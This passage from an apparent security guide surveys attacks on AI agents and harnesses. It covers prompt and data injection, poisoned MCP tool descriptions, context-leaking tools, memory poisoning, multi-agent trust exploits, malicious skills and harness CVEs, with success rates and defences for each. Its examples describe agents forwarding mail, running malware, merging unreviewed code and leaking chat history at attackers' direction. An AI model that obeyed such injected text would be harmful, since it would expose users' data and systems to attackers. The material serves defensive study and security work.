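A value near ½ adds almost nothing to *T*, while a very small one adds a lot, so one revealing question can be enough to make the overall *p* small. For example, if four questions give 0.5 and the fifth gives 0.001, *T* is about 64 and the overall *p* is about 0.005.

In the detailed results for four advertised models, this audit was correct more than 99.5% of the time. It cost between $0.003 and $0.048, plus a one-time cost of at most $0.96 to collect the official answers. *KBF* (2026), which uses questions at the edge of a model's knowledge, detected all 155 substitutions it tested and raised no false alarms on 16 genuine services.

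These results come from tests in which the wrong model answered every question. A reseller can make detection harder by replacing only some answers. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) gives a formula for the number of questions an auditor then needs:

*m* = ln(1/*δ*) / (*εq*)

Here *ε* is the share of answers from the substitute model, *q* is the chance that one such answer reveals the substitution, and *δ* is the accepted risk of missing the fraud. If *q* is 0.3 and *δ* is 0.05, the auditor needs about 100 questions when the reseller replaces 10% of answers and about 1,000 when it replaces 1%.

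A reseller can also recognise the audit questions and send only those to the real model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) includes this evasion among its attack scenarios, and Miao and colleagues acknowledge that it could defeat their method. Auditors can reduce the risk by changing their questions and hiding them among ordinary requests.

Another way to cheat is to run a compressed copy of the right model that stores its numbers less precisely. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* found that an audit can sometimes detect this, depending on the model and the questions.

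Audits can also fail honest services. These services may add a default system prompt or use different settings, and Miao and colleagues found that even small changes of this kind made some genuine models fail. *API-TAIL* (2026) tries to distinguish such changes from partial substitution. A changed setting tends to shift all of the answers, whereas partial substitution leaves a few that look out of place. A failed audit is still a good reason to question or leave a reseller, but it does not prove fraud, and a passed audit covers only the questions asked that day.

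### When one model instructs another

In some harnesses, a lead agent, called the orchestrator, splits a task among subagents, which may run on different models. One model's output then becomes instructions or advice for another.

Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, tested whether this weakens a model's defences. They tried to make 18 models install malware on a test machine in three ways:

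- When the attacker asked the agent directly, 17 of the 18 models ran the malware at least once.
- When the agent found the instruction hidden in a document, 15 did.
- When one agent read the document and asked a second agent to run the command, all 18 did.

Gemini 2.5 Pro and two Llama models resisted a command hidden in a document but ran the same command when another agent requested it. One explanation is that the handoff removes the evidence that made the command suspicious, because the second agent can't tell that the request came from hidden text.

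The 100% figure is the share of models that failed at least once. Lupinacci and colleagues tried six prompts up to three times each and called a model vulnerable if any attempt worked, so the share of attempts that succeeded may be much lower. They also told the second agent to carry out the first agent's instructions and gave it little security guidance. This design is realistic, but the result may reflect that role as much as any special trust between models. The models tested date from mid-2025.

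In a larger test from September 2026, *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) ran eight newer orchestrator models in three real harnesses, OpenCode, OpenClaw and Pi. In each task, the orchestrator could consult four subagents, one of which had a harmful goal or ignored a risk. When another subagent contradicted the risky advice, the orchestrator still followed the risky advice in 72.0% of cases on average. Such contradictions were uncommon, however. In 760 of 27,826 runs, the risky subagent kept its influence after being contradicted.

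Labels stating which subagents belonged to the orchestrator's own model family affected which ones it consulted. It obtained the risky response in 25.9% of tasks when the labels were true and in 74.6% when they were reversed. In the paper's worked examples, the set of models behind the labels also changed, so the labels may not explain the whole difference. Even so, a harness that lets a subagent describe itself gives an attacker an easy way to gain influence.

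When Mao and colleagues hid the labels, 20 of 24 measurements improved, but the score for harm at the end of the task rose slightly in two of the three harnesses. Proving that the labels were genuine made that score worse in all three. A verified identity shows which model gave the advice, but not whether someone has manipulated it, and may make bad advice more convincing.

Mixing models can also help. The orchestrator still preferred the risky response in 24.0% of cases after a correction from a model in its own family, but in only 3.3% after a correction from a model in another family. The risk spread less often when the orchestrator changed course before the first action (13.4% of cases) than when it did so afterwards (56.5%).

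An orchestrator also selects models, and because it reads language, an attacker can try to influence its choice with ordinary sentences. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) includes an attack in which injected text makes the orchestrator send compliance work to a coding agent that lacks the compliance rules. In the paper's six-agent system, attacks through the orchestrator succeeded 28% of the time, and attacks through messages between agents succeeded 31% of the time.

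A safer design builds authorisation rules into the system's structure, so that it doesn't rely on any of the models to recognise a false message. In *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) placed a forged approval in a document that one of four agents retrieved. They found that such rules could contain the attack even after the models' judgement had failed.

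### One session under several sets of data terms

The choice of model also determines which company receives the data. Each request carries the agent's whole context. A single switch late in a session can therefore send the new provider every file and password still in that context, and switching back for the next request doesn't undo the disclosure.

OpenRouter sorts its providers into three groups:

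- Providers with zero data retention (ZDR) don't routinely store prompts after processing them.
- Providers with "Safety Retention" may keep prompts and answers from any request, but only to prevent abuse and not for training.
- Other providers keep data for a stated period, and some of them may train models on it.

By default, OpenRouter does not consider these retention policies when it chooses a provider. Customers can restrict the choice for one request or for the whole account, and they can exclude providers that may train on their data. They can also require ZDR for only some groups of models. If OpenRouter can't establish a provider's policy, it assumes that the provider stores prompts and trains on them.

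The router also has its own terms. OpenRouter states that it keeps prompts only if the customer opts in or if it has to review and report child sexual abuse material. As an exception, OpenRouter may also keep data from requests to Safety Retention services, which the ZDR-only setting excludes.

That setting does not cover everything an agent uses, so OpenRouter advises customers with strict requirements to check the policies of any plugins and tools separately. According to OpenRouter's help pages, customers can't delete their activity logs, and only enterprise customers can keep all processing within the European Union. A smaller European company that must keep personal data there would therefore have to select suitable providers itself or use a different service.

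Data retention terms can differ between models from the same provider. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that it would require 30 days of data retention for its most capable models, as Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports. Anthropic argued that it needs the data to detect attacks spread over several requests. OpenAI was previewing a safety system without retention at the time, but its data documentation describes an exception under which it may keep content that its classifiers flag and have people review it.

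These differences carry over into developers' tools, where two people using the same editor and model can have different data protection. The code editor Zed requires zero data retention from the companies behind its hosted models, except for models whose data is retained for safety reasons, such as those Anthropic designates. If developers enter their own provider key, the provider's ordinary terms apply instead.

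A ZDR-only rule can also exclude the model that best resists injection, if that model requires retention. The router then has to use another. An organisation that sets such a rule should test the remaining models, because a successful injection could expose the data the rule was meant to protect.

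## How can text in a tool or its output take control of an agent?

Connecting directly to an honest provider does not protect against prompt injection, because the harness itself passes the attacker's text to the model in normal operation.

### Why models can't reliably separate data from instructions

Ordinary software can keep commands apart from data because it follows exact rules. A well-written database program stores whatever a customer types in the "name" field without running it, even if the text is a valid database command. A language model, however, receives its whole context as one sequence of tokens, with markers between the parts. Developers train models to treat these parts differently, but training produces a tendency rather than a fixed rule, so models still obey some hostile text.

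Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, express the problem as a formula. Let *I* be the instructions. Let *D*ₜ be data that a tool generates itself, such as the sender of an email, and *D*ᵤ be data that outsiders can write, such as the body of the email. The attacker adds some text, *A*, to *D*ᵤ. An ordinary injection succeeds when:

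LLM(*I*, *D*ₜ, *D*ᵤ + *A*) ≈ LLM(*I* + *A*, *D*ₜ, *D*ᵤ)

In other words, the model produces almost the same output as it would if the attacker's text had been part of the instructions.

Agents often need to follow instructions they find in data, so telling the model to ignore all such instructions would not solve this problem. A developer who asks an agent to install a project expects it to carry out the steps in the project's documentation. The model has to judge which instructions serve the user's request, and an attacker can write instructions that appear to do so.

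### From a planted email to a harmful tool call

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September 2026, gives an example. An attacker sends an email with hidden instructions for the agent to forward the last month of internal messages to an outside address. The user later asks the agent to summarise the inbox. The table lists the attack's steps and the points where a harness could stop it.

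| Step | What happens | What the harness could do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Request | The user asks for a summary, and the harness sends the model this request with the definitions of its mail tools | Offer only the tools for reading mail |
| 2. Reading | The model calls the reading tool, and the harness adds the emails to the context | Remove hidden text and scan the result for injected instructions |
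| 3. Decision | The model produces a call that forwards the messages | Nothing: the outcome depends on the model |
| 4. Check | The harness receives the call | Refuse unknown recipients, ask the user, or have a classifier review the call |
| 5. Execution | The mail tool sends the messages | Run the tool with a credential that can't send mail |

Withholding the forwarding tool, or the right to send mail, is the most dependable of these measures because it works however persuasive the email is. The other checks depend on a person or system recognising the attack. Even afterwards, the user may not notice the attack, because the agent can still deliver a normal summary.

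An attacker doesn't need to target anyone in particular. Anthropic points out that the same email sent to a thousand inboxes can compromise every agent that follows the instructions in it.

Anthropic's products check for attacks at two of these points. Software probes inspect tool results before the model acts on them, and in Claude Code's auto mode a classifier reviews outgoing tool calls. Anthropic says an attack would have to defeat both layers independently. But both may fail if the attacker's text doesn't look like an instruction and the resulting action looks like what the user wanted.

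### False data that looks trustworthy

An attacker can take control of an agent without giving it any instructions. *SPA* (2026), a paper on securing agents that work across several requests, describes a payment in which the agent follows exactly the steps the user intended but takes the bank account number from text the attacker wrote.

Choi and colleagues developed a general version of this attack, which they call agent data injection. The attacker's text imitates data that the tool itself would normally generate:

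LLM(*I*, *D*ₜ, *D*ᵤ + *A*) ≈ LLM(*I*, *D*ₜ + *A*, *D*ᵤ)

An attacker can write an email whose body imitates the end of one email record and the start of another, with a colleague named as the second sender. An ordinary program would parse this as one email, but a model may interpret it as two and treat the second as trustworthy because it appears to come from the colleague.

A model can mistake text for a new record even when the imitation is only rough. Mail and web tools often "escape" quotation marks, which means marking them as ordinary text so that they can't end a field. Escaping protects programs that follow exact rules, but against GPT-5.2 the attack still worked in 41.8% of tests with escaped quotation marks, and in 38.8% when the attacker used dollar signs instead.

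Choi and colleagues demonstrated three attacks on real products:

- **Clicking the wrong button.** A product review contained a fake "Read More" button with the same identifier as the shop's real "Buy Now" button. Agents in Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and the open-source Nanobrowser tried to read more reviews and clicked "Buy Now" instead.
- **Running a command.** A comment on GitHub imitated a second comment from one of the project's maintainers. Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI ran the command in it, although the user had asked for a fix from a maintainer.
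- **Skipping a code review.** The description of a proposed code change contained a fake record of the agent inspecting harmless code. The same three coding agents then merged the real, malicious code without looking at it.

The coding agents asked for approval before running these commands, but their explanations repeated the false information, so a user would have had little reason to object. Claude in Chrome also asked before clicking but didn't say which button. The button attack failed against OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas browser, which gives page elements random identifiers that an attacker can't easily predict. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acknowledged the reports.

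The researchers tested the attack more broadly by adding 108 data injections to AgentDojo, the set of simulated office tasks that Luo and colleagues also used, and running them against an agent based on GPT-5.2. The data injections succeeded 49.1% of the time, compared with 0.2% for the benchmark's 935 existing instruction injections.

| Defence | How it works | Data injections that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
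| None added | Relies on the model's training | 49.1% |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | Scans incoming data for injected instructions | 50.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | Has a model judge whether actions fit the user's request | 45.4% |
| IsolateGPT | Makes a plan before reading untrusted data | 40.7% |
| Random field names | Adds an unpredictable code to the name of each field | 28.7% |
| CaMeL without data rules | Has untrusted data read by a model that can't call tools | 25.0% |
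| Progent | Restricts tool calls by policy | 22.2% |
| Strict CaMeL | Also tracks where each value came from and limits its use | 0% |

Prompt Guard flagged about a third of the ordinary injections but none of the data injections. AlignmentCheck flagged 14 of the 108 attacks but identified the false data as the reason in only one case, so a person reviewing the other 13 alerts would have looked in the wrong place.

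These results come from one model and a fairly small set of attacks. The gap between 49.1% and 0.2% probably also exists because developers have had years to train models against instruction injections and little time to train them against this newer method. Choi and colleagues suggest extending the training to cover it, which may well reduce the rate. Until then, a low score on ordinary injections is weak evidence that a model can resist an attack that uses only false data.

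### Instructions in a tool's description

A harness normally sends the model the descriptions of all available tools before the model calls any of them. A poisoned description can therefore affect a session even if the malicious tool never runs.

The security company Invariant Labs demonstrated this in *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025). The researchers connected an agent to two MCP servers, a genuine one for WhatsApp and one that played the attacker. The attack had four stages:

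1. The attacker's server offered a harmless tool that returned a fact of the day, and the user approved it.
2. The server later replaced the tool's description. The new text told the model to send WhatsApp messages to the attacker's number and to include the user's chat history.
3. The user asked the agent to send an ordinary WhatsApp message. The model followed the poisoned description and changed both the recipient and the content.
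4. The harness asked the user to approve the call. The stolen messages came after a long run of spaces, so they were outside the visible part of the approval window.

Inspecting the malicious tool's code or network traffic would not have exposed the theft, because the genuine WhatsApp tool sent the data. WhatsApp's encryption didn't prevent it either, since the agent could read the messages on the user's machine and send them as a normal user would.

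The harness could have stopped the attack by storing the description the user approved and asking for approval again when it changed. It could also have shown the full message and highlighted the unfamiliar number. Neither measure would help if the description was malicious from the start and the user approved it without reading it carefully.

Invariant Labs also showed that an attacker doesn't need the malicious server. The attacker could instead send the victim a WhatsApp message containing the injection, which the agent would read when it listed recent chats. Both experiments show that the attacks are possible, but Invariant Labs didn't measure how often they succeed.

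### One tool harvesting or corrupting another's data

*Les Dissonances* (Li, Cui and colleagues, NDSS security conference, February 2026) tested how widely one tool could interfere with another. The attacker describes a malicious tool as helping a popular one, for instance by preparing the popular tool's input or checking its output. The model then calls the malicious tool just before or after the popular one.

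In one of their examples, a YouTube search tool expects its input as a comma-separated list. A malicious tool offers to prepare this list and does so, but when the search concerns a particular election candidate, it replaces the user's words with a search for a scandal about that candidate. The genuine search tool works correctly but returns misleading results. The attacker can keep the substitution code on a remote server, where somebody who inspects the installed tool won't see it.

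The same position lets the malicious tool collect data. If it runs after a tool that looks up medical information, its description can list that tool's results as an input. The model may supply them because the description presents this as a normal step in the task.

Li and colleagues built a scanner that generates such tools and tries them on test agents. They ran it against 66 real tools from LangChain and LlamaIndex, two popular collections of software for building agents. The scanner inserted a malicious tool next to at least 75% of them. Of these vulnerable tools, 72% exposed data and 68% let the attacker corrupt information, so each attack worked against roughly half of all the tools tested.

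These figures measure how many tools an attacker could exploit, not how often an average attempt would succeed. They apply only if the malicious tool is already installed, which is plausible because developers often import tools in bundles, some tool directories don't vet what they list, and attackers have already published malicious add-ons for OpenClaw. A harness can reduce the risk by loading only the tools needed for the current task.

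### Tools that draw out the agent's context

*MalTool* focused on malicious code inside a tool. A tool normally receives only the arguments the model gives it, so such code can't read the conversation unless the model passes it on or the harness stores it somewhere the tool can reach. *ContextLeak* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied how a tool's name and description could make the model pass the conversation to the tool.

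Their descriptions don't openly tell the model to reveal anything. They present the tool as a standard first step and suggest that it needs the full context to work correctly. To find effective wording, Jia and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen-3-8B, to write descriptions and tested them on 800 simulated users. If the agent ignored the tool, the description scored zero. If the agent chose it, the score was:

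*R* = 1 + ½*s* + ½*l*

Here *s* measures how closely the tool's input matched the user's private context, word by word, and *l* measures how close the two were in length. The score therefore rises first when the agent chooses the tool, and then as the tool receives a more complete copy of that context.

The researchers tested the finished descriptions on 200 other simulated users. An agent running Qwen-3-8B chose the malicious tool in 92% of cases when the target was the user's prompt, 89% when it was the conversation history and 86% when it was the list of installed tools. The agent copied the prompts almost perfectly. The descriptions also worked on models the researchers hadn't trained against, including GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini, which chose the tool in 65% to 85% of cases.

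The attack was less successful in a real harness. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose the malicious tool in 22 of 100 tests. When it did, it usually passed on most of the target text. The agent had 20 tools to choose from, while most of the simulated users had between three and five genuine ones. The lower rate could be due to the larger number of tools, the stronger model or the harness. A rate of about one in five is still high for a tool that may stay installed for months.

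Four detectors missed between 97% and 100% of the malicious descriptions. One of them, Ant Group's MCPScan, was built specifically to check MCP tools. The descriptions contain no obvious attack, and many legitimate tools also request background information, so the text alone gives a detector little evidence that a tool is malicious.

Jia and colleagues also tested versions of the small model Llama-3-8B that other researchers had trained to resist injection. Two of them, StruQ and SecAlign, selected the tool that targeted prompts 8% and 10% of the time, down from 43%. Jia and colleagues attribute this mainly to the models becoming worse at using tools, but this explanation is only partly convincing. The quality of the models' tool inputs fell, but they chose the correct tool almost as often as before (15% and 17% of the time, compared with 18%). The more important limitation is that all three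 models chose the correct tool too rarely to be a realistic basis for an agent.

A harness can also check what the model passes to each tool. A weather tool that needs only the name of a city should not receive several pages of conversation, so a strict limit on length and format would block most of the leak. Such limits are harder to apply to tools that summarise or search text, because those tools need long inputs.

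### Instructions that wait for a later session

Many agents store the user's preferences and past work in files or a database, and the harness adds relevant parts to the context of later tasks. If an injection gets the agent to save a hostile instruction, the harness can load that instruction into a later task, even after the original web page or email is gone. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in AI agents, lists this attack, called memory poisoning, among the recurring ways to make agents disclose data.

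In September 2024, the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that a hostile web page could make ChatGPT's Mac app save instructions in ChatGPT's long-term memory. The app then sent the user's later conversations, including new chats, to Rehberger's server. OpenAI blocked the channel that carried the data out, but untrusted pages could still write to the memory.

Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) tested a related attack in *AgentPoison* by placing hostile examples in the memory or knowledge base of three kinds of agent, which drove simulated cars, answered questions and handled health records. The attacks succeeded more than 80% of the time on average, although the hostile examples made up less than 0.1% of the stored entries. The attacker needed a way to write to the memory and a trigger phrase in the later request, so the result shows what an attacker can do with that access more than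 how easy it is to get.

Coding agents have a similar weakness in the instruction files that many harnesses load at the start of each session. If an agent reads a hostile bug report and copies a sentence from it into such a file, the harness will present that sentence in the next session as one of the project's own rules. The model then has less reason to reject it, and the user may have given the agent more permissions by then.

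The best time to stop injected text from persisting is when the agent saves it. A harness can ask the user before changing an instruction file, show the exact change, and record where each memory came from. After an injection, the user also has to check the saved memories and files, because closing the session doesn't remove injected text saved there.

### How often injections succeed now

A success rate means little without the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is:

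1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The table lists published results for several models. The last four rows come from the same test, but the others come from tests that used different attacks and are not directly comparable.

| Model | Test | One attempt | Several attempts |
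|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Strong attacks chosen by Gray Swan | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10, 63% after 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no added safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, no added safeguards | 0% | 0% after 200 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Gray Swan, 2026 | 0.6% | 4.9% after 10, 6.5% after 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, 2026 | 0.4% | 3.6% after 10, 4.8% after 15 |
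| Claude Fable 5.1 | Gray Swan, 2026 | 0.1% | 0.7% after 10, 1.0% after 15 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Gray Swan, 2026 | Not given | 9.2% after 15 |

The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and those for Opus 4.6 come from VentureBeat. The security company Gray Swan runs public prompt injection competitions. Its 2026 test uses 1,804 attacks from those competitions in 37 scenarios that cover coding, other tool use and control of a graphical interface.

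The simple formula, which assumes that attempts are independent, usually overestimates the effect of repeating an attack. For Opus 4.5, a 4.7% success rate for a single attempt would rise to about 99% after 100 attempts under this formula. The measured rate was 63%, which is lower but still makes success likely. The formula probably overestimates because some scenarios resist almost every attack, so further attempts there achieve little.

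Fable 5.1 did much better, with successful attacks in only five of its 7,124 test runs, or about 0.07%. Even at that rate, an attacker would have roughly a 7% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts and about a 50% chance in 1,000. Most of the successful attacks involved graphical interfaces, where the success rate after 15 attempts was 4.1%, compared with 0.3% for coding and zero for other tool use.

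About half of the coding runs triggered a safety classifier, and the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered those instead. An automatic switch like this could expose a weaker model, but here the two models had nearly the same success rate. Anthropic has since released a newer model (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

Most competing models did far worse in Gray Swan's test, with attack success rates between 24% and 53% after 15 attempts. Anthropic published this comparison, but Gray Swan ran the tests. The Claude models were tested without the extra injection defences that Anthropic adds to its products, and the other companies' models may or may not have had similar defences. It is hard to compare the models using those companies' own documents. According to VentureBeat, in mid-2026 OpenAI published a single injection score for one type of tool and Google published none,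 while Anthropic covered four types of use.

Scores also depend on how recent the attacks are. In July, The Decoder reported that attacks succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts for Opus 5 and 2.8% for Fable 5. By September, the figures for the same models were 4.8% and 6.5%. In between, Anthropic's report had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and Gray Swan had begun testing the models with their safety classifiers switched on. The earlier figures understated how often the larger set of attacks would succeed, though the models themselves may not have become weaker.

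### Attacks designed around a defence

Most of these tests use a fixed set of attacks, but a determined attacker can study a defence and change the attack when it fails. Researchers call this an adaptive attack.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences, using automated search and human testers to adapt their attacks to each one. The defences included special prompts, additional training and filters to detect injections. The original papers reported attack success rates close to zero for most of the defences, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

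A low score on a fixed test can therefore mean that the defence is strong, or only that nobody has yet tried to get around it. Luo and colleagues' attack on CaMeL likewise became far more successful once they adapted it to that design.

However, the adaptive tests gave attackers advantages that real attackers often lack. Researchers can make thousands of attempts and see how the defence responds to each. Someone who plants text on a web page may never learn whether an agent read it, and repeated failures may alert the target. But an attacker who can buy access to the same model and harness can test the text privately and plant only a version that worked.

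Developers have started to include adaptive attacks in their own tests. Anthropic tested its Chrome extension against an automated attacker that combined known techniques and had 100 attempts in each environment. This test is harder to pass than one using a fixed list of attacks, but an attacker limited to known techniques won't find a new one such as agent data injection.

### Can better models solve the problem?

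Some people expect training and classifiers to make successful injections rare enough for ordinary use, and the recent results support them. The Decoder suggested that Opus 5 may have solved the problem for browsers, after Anthropic reported no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios. The low rates for Fable 5.1 were also measured without Anthropic's dedicated injection defences, so Anthropic products that include those defences may have even lower rates. Email users already accept a similar risk, since spam filters miss some fraudulent messages but stop enough to keep email useful.

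Others argue that only limits outside the model are reliable. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. An email that works against a popular model may work against thousands of its users at once, so the average success rate can understate the potential damage. Zero successes in 129 scenarios is also consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2%, even if those scenarios are a fair sample of real attacks.

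External limits can interfere with an agent's normal work and still miss attacks. In the tests by Choi and colleagues, strict CaMeL stopped every data injection, but the agent completed only 36.5% of its normal tasks, compared with 86.5% without CaMeL. A less strict version let 23.1% of the attacks through, partly because a programming error caused it to lose track of which data was untrusted. With Progent, the agent completed 81.4% of the tasks, but Progent stopped only about half of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

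The better choice depends on how much damage one successful attack could do. If an agent only summarises public web pages and can't send data anywhere, a model with Fable 5.1's resistance is probably enough, because a rare failure would produce little more than a bad summary. If an agent can make payments or change a company's live systems, a single successful attack could do serious damage, and the attacker can keep trying. A resistant model is worth having for that agent, but the harness should also block the most damaging actions unless they pass a check that the attacker's text can't influence.

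## What can an attacker reach through a harness on the user's own machine?

A harness on a laptop normally runs its tools with the user's own access, so a hijacked agent can do almost anything its user can. It can read source code, private documents, saved cloud logins and SSH keys. It can copy the cookies that keep a browser signed in, which may let an attacker use an account without its password. It can also connect to devices on the home or office network that an outsider couldn't reach from the internet.

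An attacker's command has the same access whether the attacker got in through hostile text, a tampered answer or a malicious tool.

### An agent that is always on

OpenClaw is an open-source personal agent that Peter Steinberger first released, under another name, in November 2025. It can use models from many providers, including models that run on the user's own hardware. People usually talk to it through a messaging app such as WhatsApp, Telegram or Signal. It can run shell commands, edit files, browse the web and send messages on the user's behalf.

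OpenClaw has a control process, which its developers call the Gateway, that runs permanently in the background and connects the messaging apps, the tools and the model. It isn't an API gateway like LiteLLM. According to freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw*, it handles routing, logins and sessions. Because the Gateway never stops, a hostile message can reach the agent while the owner is asleep, and a hijacked agent can schedule jobs that continue after the conversation ends.

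OpenClaw's maintainers describe most security failures as simple cases in which somebody sent the agent a message and it did what the message asked. Most messaging channels therefore answer a stranger with a pairing code and ignore the message until the owner approves the sender. Pairing does not control what the agent reads, so an approved user can still ask it to summarise a web page that contains a prompt injection.

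Everyone who can message an agent shares its permissions. If a company connects one agent to a Slack workspace, any employee with access can try to make it use a colleague's files or credentials. The maintainers don't claim to protect these users from each other. They recommend a separate control process, with separate credentials, for each group of people who trust one another.

The table combines the maintainers' general security guidance with the defaults in OpenClaw's *Sandboxing* and OpenClaw's *Security*.

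| Setting | Default | What it means for an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Connections to the control process | Same machine only, except in container images, which accept outside connections | Most home installations are not directly reachable from the internet |
| Messages from strangers | A pairing code on most channels | A stranger usually needs the owner's approval |
| Shell commands | Run without approval | A hijacked agent can act at once |
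| Sandbox | Off | Commands can reach the user's files and network |
| Sending messages | Allowed across conversations and apps | An attack that arrives in one app can spread through another |

OpenClaw's defaults thus restrict access fairly strictly but place few limits on what happens after someone gets in. The maintainers call the lack of command approval a deliberate choice for a single trusted user. They also close most reports of prompt injection without action unless the attack bypasses a login, a policy or a sandbox. This is a sensible way to sort bug reports, since no patch can make a model immune to prompt injection. But a default installation has no sandbox or approval step to bypass, so an attack that the maintainers don't count as a vulnerability can still take over the user's machine.

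### Taking over OpenClaw with one click

The most serious early flaw in OpenClaw, CVE-2026-25253, did not involve the model. Owners can manage the agent through a web page, and their browser stores a token that proves who they are. OSV's *GHSA-g8p2-7wf7-98mq* (2026), which reproduces the project's advisory, and depthfirst's *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* describe the attack:

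1. The victim clicks a link that opens the management page. The link contains a different address for the control process, which belongs to the attacker.
2. The page accepts this address without checking it, connects automatically and sends the token.
3. The attacker uses the token to log in to the real control process on the victim's machine.
4. The attacker turns off command confirmation and any sandboxing, then runs a command.

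Accepting connections only from the same machine didn't prevent this, because the attack went through the victim's own browser, which was on that machine. Sandboxing and approval prompts didn't help either, because an attacker with the stolen token could switch them off.

The maintainers fixed the flaw in version 2026.1.29, at the end of January. The page now asks the user to confirm a new address before it connects. Anyone who may have clicked such a link also has to replace the token.

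In a related flaw, one of OpenClaw's tools accepted an address for the control process as an argument, so a caller could point it at other services on the machine, devices on the local network or the internal address where a cloud server collects its own credentials. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-26322*, the connection usually failed, but a caller who saw the errors could use them to find out which services existed. Since version 2026.2.14, the tool has accepted only the local control process or the remote address the owner has configured.

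The maintainers have also limited which of its own settings a hijacked agent can change. OpenClaw's configuration tool blocks changes to the rules for running commands, and an agent can change only a short list of other settings. These limits wouldn't stop an attacker who had the owner's token.

Some owners make the control process reachable from the internet, often to use it away from home. The anonymous website uinat.pages.dev reports more than 21,000 exposed installations, about 30% of them on Alibaba's cloud service. This is a rough indication at best. OpenClaw refuses connections without a login by default, so an exposed installation isn't necessarily open to everyone. If the 30% figure is right, many people run this "local" agent on a rented server. An attacker there would find fewer personal files but could still use every account the owner had connected to the agent.

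### Malicious skills

OpenClaw users can add abilities by installing skills, which are folders of written instructions, sometimes with code. Anyone can publish one on ClawHub, the project's marketplace. In early 2026, the security company Koi audited all 2,857 skills there and found 341 malicious ones, or about 12%. Koi's *ClawHavoc* attributes 335 of them to what appears to be a single campaign. By 16 February, Koi's count had risen to 824, but ClawHub had grown to more than 10,700 skills, so the malicious share had fallen to under 8%.

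Skills in the main campaign looked like ordinary tools, such as video summarisers or cryptocurrency wallet trackers, but their instructions told the user to install a "prerequisite" that was malware. On a Mac, the malware was a version of Atomic Stealer, which criminals can rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. It steals saved passwords, browser data, SSH keys, messaging sessions, documents and the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet.

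Many of the instructions asked the user, not the agent, to paste a command into a terminal. In those cases, a sandbox around the agent would not have stopped the malware, because the user would have run it outside the sandbox.

The other six skills used different methods. Two did the job they advertised but also opened a backdoor when someone used their search function. One posed as a weather tool and sent the file containing OpenClaw's keys to an outside server. These counts of malicious skills don't measure how many people fell victim to them.

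ClawHub responded by checking published skills with VirusTotal, a service that runs many virus scanners, and with its own scanner, ClawScan. Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks, still found five malicious skills available between February and May 2026. Two of them used nearly the same fake prerequisite as the original campaign, and one of those had passed the automated checks. A third hid its malicious command in a file with 22 megabytes of padding, because many scanners skip very large files.

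The remaining two skills contained no conventional malware. One made the agent recommend financial products through links that earned its publisher a commission, and the publisher could change the products at any time. The other had agents pool cryptocurrency in its operator's wallet to inflate the price of a new token. Virus scanners look for harmful code, so they are poorly suited to skills like these, where the harm comes from plain-language instructions and the agent's authority to advise or pay.

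Unit 42 reported all five skills, and OpenClaw deleted them and banned the accounts. In June, ClawHub announced that NVIDIA would also help screen skills. Because the scanners missed these five, a "pass" is not a good enough reason to give a skill access to a bank account. Nobody knows how many others the scanners missed, so the five cases don't show how often they fail.

Plugins, which extend OpenClaw itself, are even riskier because they run inside the control process, where the sandbox doesn't apply. OpenClaw scans them before installation and blocks those with critical findings. Its maintainers also advise users to pin exact versions, but a pin helps only if the harness enforces it. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) describes Plugin4Shell, a flaw that AIR Security disclosed in September. Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI all requested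 the reviewed version of a plugin but never checked that the files they received matched it.

### A project that chooses its own router

An attacker who can change the address to which a harness sends its requests can also control where the user's requests go. Working for the security company Check Point, Donenfeld and Vanunu found such a flaw in Claude Code, which they describe in *Caught in the Hook* (2026).

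Claude Code lets a project carry its own settings file, so that everyone who works on the project gets the same configuration. This file could set the address for requests to the model, so an attacker could publish a project that sent those requests to their own server. When a developer downloaded the project and started Claude Code in it, the harness sent several requests before the developer had said whether they trusted the folder. Each request contained the developer's API key in readable form, and some also included file names and descriptions of recent changes.

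An attacker who stole one developer's key could use the model for free and also reach the files that the developer's whole team shares in an Anthropic workspace. Any key that belongs to the workspace can upload or delete those files. Anthropic's service blocks direct downloads of uploaded files, but Donenfeld and Vanunu got around this by using the key to ask Claude for a copy, which they could then download.

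Anthropic's fix makes Claude Code wait until the user has trusted the folder before it sends any request. Check Point dates the fix to 28 December 2025, while The Hacker News (2026) lists it under version 2.0.65 and dates it to January 2026, the month Anthropic published its advisory.

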